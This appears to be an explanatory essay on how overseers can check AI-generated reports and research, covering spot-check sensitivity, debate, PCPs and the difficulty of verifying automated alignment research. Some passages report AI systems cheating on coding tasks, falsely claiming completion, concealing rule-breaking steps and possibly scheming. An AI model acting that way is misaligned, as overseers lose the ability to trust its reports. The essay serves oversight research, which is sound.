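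By contrast, a single false statement would disprove the claim that all 300 statements in the report are true, and one random check has only a 1 in 300 chance of finding that statement.

The numbers 4 and 300 are the *fractional block sensitivities* of these two conclusions. Suppose a dishonest author picks sub-claims at random to get wrong, always choosing enough to make the conclusion false, but keeping each one's chance of being wrong as low as possible. If 1/ρ is the lowest limit the author can keep every sub-claim's chance within, the fractional block sensitivity is ρ. For "all 300 statements are true", the author picks one statement at random, so each has a 1 in 300 chance of being false. For the studies, the author has to misjudge a quarter of the supposed supporters, so ρ is 4.

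The formal definition is a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest total that satisfies a set of simple inequalities. Call a set of sub-claims *B* a sensitive block if the conclusion would be wrong when the report's answers are wrong on exactly the sub-claims in *B*. Each block gets a weight *w*(*B*), and ρ is the result of the following problem:

maximise the sum of *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks,
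where every *w*(*B*) ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1

Dividing the weights by their total gives the dishonest author's probabilities. The overseer has a matching problem, which gives each of the *q* sub-claims a weight *t*:

minimise *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t_q*,
where every *t_i* ≥ 0 and the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1

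Both problems have the same answer, ρ, by a standard theorem. Suppose the overseer divides these weights by their total and uses the results as probabilities for choosing what to check. Then, whenever the conclusion is false, each check has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a wrong answer, which is the best chance that any way of choosing can guarantee.

The weights matter when some sub-claims affect the conclusion more than others. Suppose the report counts the steel as strong enough if the maker's certificate is genuine and at least five of nine test samples pass, and it states that the certificate is genuine and all nine passed. A fake certificate alone would make the conclusion false, as would five failed samples. The best weights are 1 for the certificate and 1/5 for each sample, which add up to 2.8. The overseer should therefore check the certificate with 36% probability and each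 sample with 7% probability. If the conclusion is false, one check then has at least a 36% chance of exposing an error. Picking one of the ten sub-claims with equal probability would give only a 10% chance if only the certificate claim were false.

### From one step to a long argument

Deciding whether a study is sound may itself be too hard for the judge. Li and colleagues therefore propose a debate in which a defender keeps dividing claims into smaller ones:

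1. The defender answers the question, divides it into *q* sub-claims and states which of them are true. Under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, these answers have to lead to the defender's overall answer.
2. The attacker calculates the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, the defender loses. A defender who counts only 50 of 99 studies as support would lose here, because one misjudged study could overturn the majority, which makes the sensitivity 50.
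3. Otherwise, the attacker picks one sub-claim at random, using the probabilities from the second linear program. The defender then has to divide that sub-claim in the same way.
4. After *d* divisions, the judge decides whether the defender's answer to the last sub-claim is right. The defender wins if it is.

If the defender's first answer is false, the defender loses with a probability of at least

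1/ρ*ᵈ*

If the defender's overall answer is false, at least one of the sub-claim answers that lead to it must be wrong, because correct answers to all the sub-claims would lead to the correct overall answer. The wrongly answered sub-claims form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, so the attacker picks a wrongly answered one with probability at least 1/ρ. If so, the defender has another false answer to defend in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After *d* rounds, the judge faces a wrong answer with probability at least (1/ρ)ᵈ. A defender who breaks the rules loses sooner.

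With 99 sub-claims in each division and three divisions, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 end points. If ρ is 4, a single debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. Running the debate 191 times raises this to 95%. The judge decides one small claim each time, and the defender never has to write out the whole argument, because each debate involves only 3 × 99 = 297 sub-claims. These 191 checks are enough because a false conclusion requires many errors. If the defender counts 66 of 99 sub-claims as support at every step, a false conclusion requires at least 17³ = 4,913 wrong answers at the bottom.

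The attacker doesn't have to know which sub-claims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them. This avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw. Prover-estimator debate covers the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The new guarantee holds for each question, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other does.

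A truthful defender always wins if it can answer every sub-question and divide the claim in a way that stays within the limit. If no such division exists, it loses even though its answer is true. The guarantee also depends on the rule from the first step. If most studies of the paint used a flawed test, "most studies support it" may be a bad reason to believe the paint works, and no amount of sampling under that rule will reveal the flaw.

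### Why no cleverer choice of checks can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of checks. It applies to every method that treats human judgment as a black box, meaning a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. If each division has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a method that is right with probability 1 − ε, whether the conclusion is true or false, needs at least

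(1 − 2ε)ρ*ᵈ* checks

For 95% reliability with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, this comes to 58, so the 191 debates are within a small factor of the best possible. For "all 300 claims are true", the same formula gives 270 checks.

The proof shows that, however a checker chooses its *m* checks, there is a set of end points whose answers, if wrong, would overturn the conclusion, and the checker has at most an *m*/ρ*ᵈ* chance of looking at any of them. If only those answers were wrong, the checker would usually see nothing unusual. Giving the checker the full argument from the start doesn't help, and neither does letting it choose each check after seeing earlier results. The end points must be different questions, because a single check could settle 300 copies of the same claim.

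The limit includes the checks of both the judge and the honest attacker, so a person doesn't necessarily have to make all 58. If the attacker can judge the end points itself, it can search for an error and show the judge only that error.

### Saving the judge's time

The method in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* divides the work in that way. The attacker searches the defender's full written argument for a false step. In the example with three divisions, this would need only one human judgment, but Li and colleagues point out that the machines' work would still grow in proportion to the number of end points, which is 970,299 here. With more divisions, that work soon becomes impossible even for fast machines. Ten divisions would give about 9 × 10¹⁹ end points, while ρ¹⁰ would be about a million.

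*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies the judge's share of the work separately, counting how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose the defender writes down the result of every step in a calculation with a million simple logical steps, and the attacker points to a step whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge can decide the dispute by reading 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step and three give its result and its two inputs.

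More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Making the judge's choices random does not lower this number in the cases that matter most. The judge's reading time is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck for an overseer. The hard part is finding the false step, which the theory assumes the attacker can always do.

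### Spot checks with a single model

Debate needs two models of similar ability, at least one of them honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi ask whether an overseer could instead question a single model that may be lying. An earlier result shows that this can't work in general.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, studied calculations that consult a random oracle, an imaginary source that gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer whenever that question is repeated. They proved that for some of these calculations, the number of questions the checker has to ask the oracle grows in proportion to the length of the calculation, however the prover presents its case. This holds even if the checker can question the prover over many rounds and the prover has limited computing power.

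The reason is that the oracle's answers follow no pattern. If a conclusion depends on every one of a million answers, a prover can change one of them, and a checker who doesn't ask that question can't notice. Human judgment is less random, since someone who calls one weld cracked will probably say the same about a similar one. But a method that treats judgment as a black box doesn't use such patterns, so it would have to work even if the answers were random.

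Chen, Kalai and Xi found two kinds of calculation that escape the problem. The first is a *robust* calculation, whose result stays the same if a small share of the answers it relies on are wrong. For these, a checker can use the following procedure:

1. The model answers all the questions that the calculation involves. It sends the checker a short digital fingerprint of the full list, so that it cannot change an answer later without detection.
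2. The model gives a cryptographic proof that the answers behind the fingerprint lead to the stated result. The checker can verify this proof without redoing the calculation.
3. The checker picks some positions in the list at random. The model reveals the answers there and shows that they match the fingerprint, and the checker compares them with its own source, such as a human expert.

Suppose a model examines 10,000 photographs of a bridge and finds rust in 3,000, and the report concludes that fewer than half show rust. If that conclusion is false, at least 5,000 photographs show rust, so the model must have misjudged at least 2,000, or 20%. An engineer who checks 21 random photographs then has at least a 99% chance of finding a misjudged one. Checking 21 would also be enough for ten million photographs if the model found rust in the same proportion.

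The checker needs roughly 1/ε checks if the result stays correct even when a share ε of the answers are wrong. The procedure relies on cryptography that a model with enough computing power could break. Chen, Kalai and Xi also describe a version without this weakness, but it needs more communication, and more checks if some questions depend on the answers to others.

They suggest that many tasks could become robust through repetition, for example by putting each question to several people and following the majority. This protects against individual mistakes in judging, but it doesn't make it any easier to check whether *every* claim is true. Suppose five people judge each of the bridge report's 300 claims, and a model reports that all 1,500 judgments were favourable. Misreporting three judgments on one claim is enough to hide an error. A random check of one judgment then has a 3 in 1,500,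 or 1 in 500, chance of exposing it, so the sensitivity has risen from 300 to 500.

The second exception applies if the answers are the values of a polynomial, a formula such as *x*³ − 2*x* + 5, whose highest power (its degree) is not too large. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1,000 have the same value at no more than 1,000 points. If a model gives the wrong polynomial, and the checker compares it with the right one at one point chosen at random from a billion, the chance of missing the difference is at most one in a million. A single check is therefore enough, even if the conclusion depends on every answer.

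Human judgment has no such formula. The checker would have to ask about points between the real questions, and nobody can judge a claim "between" the bridge's opening date and the thickness of its girders. A database can be extended to a polynomial, but the checker then needs a trustworthy way to calculate the extra values, which depend on the whole database. Chen, Kalai and Xi have not yet tested their methods in practice, and they leave open which real oversight tasks are robust enough.

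### Rewriting a proof so that one error shows up everywhere

Formal proofs allow a much stronger kind of spot check. The *PCP theorem* (short for "probabilistically checkable proof") shows that an author can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits. A correctly rewritten proof always passes. If a statement is false, every supposed proof of it fails with a fixed probability, whatever its length, as Sudan explains in *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs*. Reading three bits can be enough for a useful check, and repeating the check with new random choices makes a mistake as unlikely as the checker wants.

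A single wrong step among millions is hard to find, so the rewriting uses error-correcting codes, which were developed to protect messages from damage by spreading each piece of information over many symbols. In a simple version with 300 steps, each step gets a number that is 0 if the step is right and something else if it is wrong. If only one step is wrong, one random check of this list has a 1 in 300 chance of finding it. But exactly one polynomial of degree at most 299 passes through all 300 numbers, and the author can write down its values at 30,000 other points. Unless the polynomial is zero everywhere, it is zero at no more than 299 points. So even if only one step is wrong, at least 99% of the new values are not zero, and checking one at random will almost certainly reveal the error.

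A dishonest author could write down 30,000 zeros. A real construction therefore includes more tables, along with random tests of whether each table comes from a polynomial (or another suitable code) and whether the tables are consistent with each other. These tests account for most of the difficulty in proving the theorem.

The rewritten proof is longer than the original, and researchers have spent three decades trying to shorten it. In November 2026, Gay and Jeronimo, in *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n)*, reduced its length to a multiple of *n* log *n* for a problem given as a circuit with *n* gates and wires. The checker reads a fixed number of bits. If the circuit has no solution, each round of checking has at least a one-half chance of detecting this, so the chance of accepting a false statement after 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Their code also spreads a violation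 in one place over a fixed share of a longer table. The result describes how the length grows, so it doesn't show that such proofs would be short enough to use in practice.

### What passing the test proves

A passing proof shows that the theorem is true, apart from the small chance of an unlucky sample, but not that every step in the author's original proof was right. The author may have repaired a mistake while rewriting the proof, and the checker reads only the new version. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) point out in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* that their checker may also accept a rewritten proof with a few wrong symbols. Acceptance still guarantees that a correct proof exists, and a simple procedure can recover one from the damaged text.

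An overseer could try to get around this by making the theorem "every step in this text is valid". The text would then be part of the statement to be proved. But Babai and colleagues require the statement to be in an error-correcting code, because the checker could otherwise accept a proof of a slightly different statement. Some trusted program would have to read the whole text to encode it. While reading it, that program could also check the steps, as Lean's kernel does.

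In 1991, Babai and colleagues imagined using the method to let one reliable PC supervise many supercomputers with untested hardware and software. The supercomputers would do slightly more work to produce a checkable record, and only the PC would have to be trustworthy. This is close to what an overseer of AI systems wants, but the method only works for tasks with exact rules.

An ordinary report has no such rules. A program can calculate whether a logical step follows from two others, but no formula determines whether a photograph shows a crack. The code also mixes the results of many steps into each new entry, so an engineer would have no way to judge an entry that combines a crack, a date and a corrosion rate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that the PCP theorem is false for calculations that may consult a black box. Rewriting a report could at best confirm that its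 conclusions follow from its premises, as a Lean proof does.

One might replace the human judge with a model trained to predict human verdicts, since the model's code can be inspected. A proof could then establish what verdict the model would give on every claim, but not whether people would agree or whether the verdicts are right.

### Giving a conclusion support that is easy to check

Authors can make conclusions take much less work to verify by supporting them with plenty of evidence and a clear margin. The table uses the earlier example of the 99 studies of the paint. Its last column shows how many of the studies counted as supporting the conclusion an overseer must examine at random to have a 95% chance of finding a misjudged one if the conclusion is false.

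| Studies the report counts as support | Misjudged studies needed to overturn the majority | Fractional block sensitivity | Studies to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 21 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 6 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 5 |

A conclusion supported by 55 studies takes less than half as much checking as one supported by a bare majority. Before drawing the sample, an overseer can ask the AI system to state the rule behind each main conclusion and how many items support it. If the margin is small, the overseer can check everything or ask for more evidence.

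The sampled claims also have to be the ones the rule requires. Suppose 66 studies all rely on the same faulty measurements. A judge who examines whether each study is sound may discover the fault in the first one, while a judge who only confirms that each study praises the paint will accept all 66. Any assumption that all the evidence shares should have its own check, like the steel certificate.

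Many engineering conclusions depend on a series of claims that must all be correct. If the safe load of the bridge depends on 20 measurements, and an error in any of them could make it wrong, the sensitivity of that conclusion is 20. A second, independent line of evidence can lower the sensitivity. Suppose a load test is also enough on its own to establish the safe load, and the test depends on only five claims. The sensitivity then falls to 5, because an overseer who confirms those five claims no longer needs the 20 measurements. Repeating the original calculation with the same measurements would not lower the sensitivity.

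None of this makes it easier to establish that a report contains no false claim. A report that counts 66 of 99 studies as support can be wrong about 16 of them and still reach the right conclusion about the paint. If only one study is misjudged, an overseer who samples ten to test that conclusion may well miss it.

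## What if no one can judge the single claims, as in a new theory?

The methods so far all end with a claim that somebody or something can judge, such as "this certificate is genuine" or "9 is prime". A new theory may contain no such claims. Suppose the bridge report relies on an AI system's new theory of how steel ages, and the theory's central assumption is about a process that no engineer has studied. Dividing the assumption into smaller ones gives the engineers more statements they can't judge, and picking a random sample of those doesn't make them easier to judge.

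The same problem arises when an AI system argues that another AI system is safe. Many researchers hope to have AI systems do much of *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. People would then have to decide whether to believe the results.

### Wrong without any intent to deceive

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this plan could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. All four work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, was among the inventors of debate. By a safety assessment they mean an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

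1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model is safe, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and waiting. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal about the model.
2. Such judgments are "fuzzy", meaning that they have no clear criteria and experts may disagree about them. Some are also hard to supervise, because people get them systematically wrong. A system that learns from people's verdicts will learn their errors too.
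3. The errors that remain are hard to spot. Training rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so it favours the mistakes they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, and may come to rely on concepts that people can't follow.
4. Somebody has to combine many results into one estimate. The results share assumptions, methods and authors, so they can all be misleading for the same reason. An assessment that treats them as independent will be too confident, even if every single paper is correct about its own experiment.

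Suppose an overseer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that the model passed, and a safe model is twice as likely as a scheming one to pass each test. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming model is as likely to pass as a safe one. The chance of scheming then falls only to 9%, and ninety more papers that rely on the same theory would hardly lower it further.

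Scientists make errors of judgment too, and usually recover from them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium called the aether carried light waves. They gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't count on this kind of correction, because researchers may discover their mistake by releasing a dangerous model.

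They also doubt that debate would solve the problem. Debate usually relies on sub-claims that logically imply the conclusion, but the sub-claims in a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody fully knows. The spot checks in the last section have a similar limitation, because they need a rule agreed beforehand for getting from the sub-claims to the conclusion.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, and some parts of it have better support than others. There is good evidence that models share errors, since a panel of 32 can be worth only about two independent votes. There is also solid evidence that AI systems misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said in 29% of samples that it had finished. But Bowkis and colleagues say only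 that AI research could contain more *undetectable* errors than human research, and these cases don't show that it does, because people caught them.

### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

The best-known reason for hope is that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it (Leike, 2023, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*). For example, finding a bug in a large program is hard, but confirming it is easy once somebody names the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he believes this also holds for academic research, "including alignment research".

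Leike sorts tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided. On level two, they need an AI assistant to point out flaws but can confirm each flaw themselves. On level three, they need an assistant whose work is itself on level two, and so on. If a piece of alignment research is on level two, people with an assistant can in principle catch any flaw in it. Leike also points out that nobody knows how to tell which level an idea is on, and that a system has an incentive to produce proposals with flaws on a higher level than its reviewers can judge.

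Other tasks take longer to judge than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Checking every statement in an essay can likewise take longer than writing it.

Finding a diet that really is healthy is at least as hard as testing one, which fits Leike's principle, but Wei is talking about proposing any diet, healthy or not. An overseer of AI systems is usually in the situation Wei describes, because a system can write a hundred theories of steel in an afternoon and most of them may be wrong. Even if judging a theory is easier than discovering it, judging it may still be too hard for anyone available.

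Leike also argues that if good research were no easier to judge than to produce, researchers could never convince one another of a good idea, and everybody would have to discover it alone. That shows people can recognise some good ideas, but they can also accept bad ones, as physicists did for decades with the aether.

By January 2026, Leike had become more optimistic overall, but he writes in *Alignment is not solved* that his team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without making much progress. He still thinks automated research can go ahead, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment and will be able to read and understand the work of a system about as good as they are. This answers part of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, but they point out that fuzzy judgments are also hidden inside tasks that look measurable. Someone testing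 a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make the test and how to read an ambiguous result. A reviewer can't check these choices separately, because they occur throughout the work.

### Judging the process as well as the text

An overseer who can't judge a text may still be able to judge how it was produced. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith calls judging the text itself output-focused evaluation and judging how it was produced process-focused evaluation. A physicist would assess a string theory textbook by reading its arguments, while anyone else would look at the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

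In practice people mix the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but that is a good reason only if Bob couldn't have invented such a story. The same text is therefore weaker evidence when a more capable author wrote it. Reviewers also usually have reason to think their human colleagues are trying to get things right, and Carlsmith notes that such reasons are harder to find with AI systems.

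Logs and code can reveal faults that don't show in the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. Both tended to choose which experiments to report by looking at the results on the test data, which makes a method seem better than it is. A reader of the finished paper sees only one good result. When a language model was asked whether a piece of work had faults of this kind, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well.

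An auditor can look for those known kinds of malpractice, but a new theory may be false even if the process behind it was flawless. Carlsmith therefore expects the difficulty of checking to depend on the field. It is least where people can measure success with a number, and moderate in ordinary science, where they can test ideas with experiments and mathematics. It is greatest in what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, where people can only think and argue. Relativity was original but isn't conceptual in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions.

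Carlsmith concludes that AI systems should first automate the experimental part of alignment research, and people should then use this work to develop better ways of judging the conceptual part. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that interpreting the experiments is one of the fuzzy tasks. Both agree that a safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to decide what the experiments together show.

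### Predictions made in advance

When nobody can judge a theory's single claims, the most direct test is whether its predictions come true. A failed prediction counts against the theory as a whole, and a successful one supports it more if the result was surprising. Suppose engineers give the new theory of steel a 10% chance of being right. It implies that an old bridge has cracks at a certain joint, and they look and find them. If they had thought cracks there were 50% likely even if the theory were wrong, its chance of being right rises only to 18%. If they had thought cracks were only 5% likely in that case, it rises to 69%.

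Researchers have now measured how well models can predict the results of AI research without any new theory. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to machine-learning programs. Five models then predicted the new scores from the code and a description of each change. In 82% of cases, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall. It was less accurate about the size of the change, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large changes in score.

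If a theory of machine learning gets the direction right eight times out of ten, that is no evidence for the theory, because Opus 5.5 can do as well without it. Even ten correct directions in a row would happen 14% of the time at that level of skill, if the cases are independent. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgment of models and human experts, judges predictions against even simpler baselines, such as guessing that the next experiment will score the same as the last one. An overseer should ask for predictions that differ from the forecasts of both Opus 5.5 and these baselines.

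It also helps to know which predictions to trust. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences, human experts correctly predicted about 80% of the results they considered predictable and about 5% of those they thought only an experiment could determine. The models tested had no comparable ability to tell when their own predictions were reliable. An overseer therefore can't skip an experiment just because the model is confident of the result.

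Correct predictions still don't establish every claim in a theory. Newton's theory of gravity correctly predicted where astronomers would find Neptune, but it later failed to account fully for Mercury's orbit. Bowkis and colleagues describe a further limit for safety. A system that correctly predicts the results of honesty tests has shown that it understands the tests, but no number of correct predictions can show that the tests measure honesty.

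### Planted flaws in research designs

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge whether an experiment is designed so that its result would support the intended conclusion. The researchers took experiments from well-regarded machine-learning papers and had a model introduce one flaw into each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. For example, a flawed design might give the new method more tuning than its rival. This produced 1,858 pairs of a published design and a flawed one.

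In 77.9% of pairs, Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder design whichever one was shown first, compared with 25% for guessing. When it scored each design separately, as a reviewer of a single proposal would, the sounder one got the higher score only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test somewhat understates the models' ability, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for several models, and because people with graduate training in the field, who reviewed a sample, confirmed the flaw in only an estimated 86% of pairs. But real proposals may be harder to judge, because they can have several flaws at once, some of which nobody can settle without running the experiment.

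The models often identified the problem but then excused it. One objected to a design because it left failed cases out of the results, but praised the same decision when the two designs appeared in reverse order. Models also tended to prefer a flawed design if it was more detailed, disclosed the questionable step or followed common practice. On a set of difficult pairs, they did better when told that one design contained a flaw. An overseer should therefore ask a model to find the flaw in a proposal rather than judge whether it is sound, and expect more false alarms.

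The results for scientific programs are no better. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor that read programs without running tests flagged 61.7% of the faulty ones and 19.8% of the correct ones. At these rates, if one program in ten is faulty, only about a quarter of the flagged programs will be faulty. Some flags on correct programs did point to real problems, such as instructions that contradicted themselves.

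All these tests used models as judges. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a whole body of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether AI helps people notice them. For AI-written alignment theory, tests with human judges are still only proposals. They would also cover only flaws that somebody understands well enough to plant, and the worst flaw in a new theory may be one that nobody has thought of.

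### Withheld answers

An overseer can also set problems whose answers are known but which the AI system has never seen. In Carlsmith's version, developers would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to work them out with the model's help. If they succeed, the same procedure might be trustworthy for questions that nobody has answered. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects completed after a model's training data ends. They also want to test whether AI systems can forecast groups of related events, which would show directly whether the systems can combine dependent evidence. These experiments, too, are only proposals.

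A simpler form of withholding is already in use. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten faults, including deception and flattery. For each fault, the agents could use several tests to improve their methods, but the researchers hid one further test from them. For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the result on the hidden test.

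A withheld answer becomes less useful as a check each time someone uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues used the hidden tests to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a different check to evaluate their choices. They had a separate program hold long conversations with the trained models and try to provoke bad behaviour.

### The author's record on checkable work

If a system has done well on work that people can check, they have some reason to trust it on work they can't. AI agents have recently done well on checkable research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability the training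 recovered. Anthropic reports that two of its researchers recovered 23% after seven days, and that the agents recovered 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

But The Decoder reports that the gain vanished in production. The agents had found something that worked very well on the small models in the experiment but did not carry over even to a closely related use.

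Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the agents' best methods did better. But the agents had an advantage because they could test and revise their methods for up to 48 hours, while the researchers got no second attempt. Monitoring programs also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, a figure that excludes any cheating they missed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others concealed a step that broke the rules.

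One of the study's precautions would also be useful for theories. Before an agent saw any results, it had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it could not change afterwards. Another model compared the paper with the code. This prevents an author from inventing a reason for a result after seeing it.

It's hard to say how far a good record extends beyond the problems people can check. Carlsmith suggests training a system on easy physics problems, testing it on harder ones that researchers can still check, and using the result to estimate how it will do on ones they can't. Bansal and colleagues' study shows how uncertain that estimate would be. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in results on one machine-learning task and 2% on another, although both tasks came from the same collection and people could check both.

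Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults, partly in response to Bowkis and colleagues, so that they could test whether a method worked instead of relying on a fallible reviewer. A more cautiously titled version of Chen and colleagues' paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

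*Automation collapse*, a post from the AI Security Institute's team for safety arguments, explains why testing alone doesn't solve this problem. If people accept an AI system's safety method because the resulting models pass certain experiments, they still need an argument that a model which passes is safe, just as they would for a method a person had invented. The alternative is to follow the AI system's own reasoning, which brings back the original difficulty of judging its claims. The post recommends writing the argument down before the automated research begins, and asking whether a simpler scheme, in which people define more of the structure, would work.
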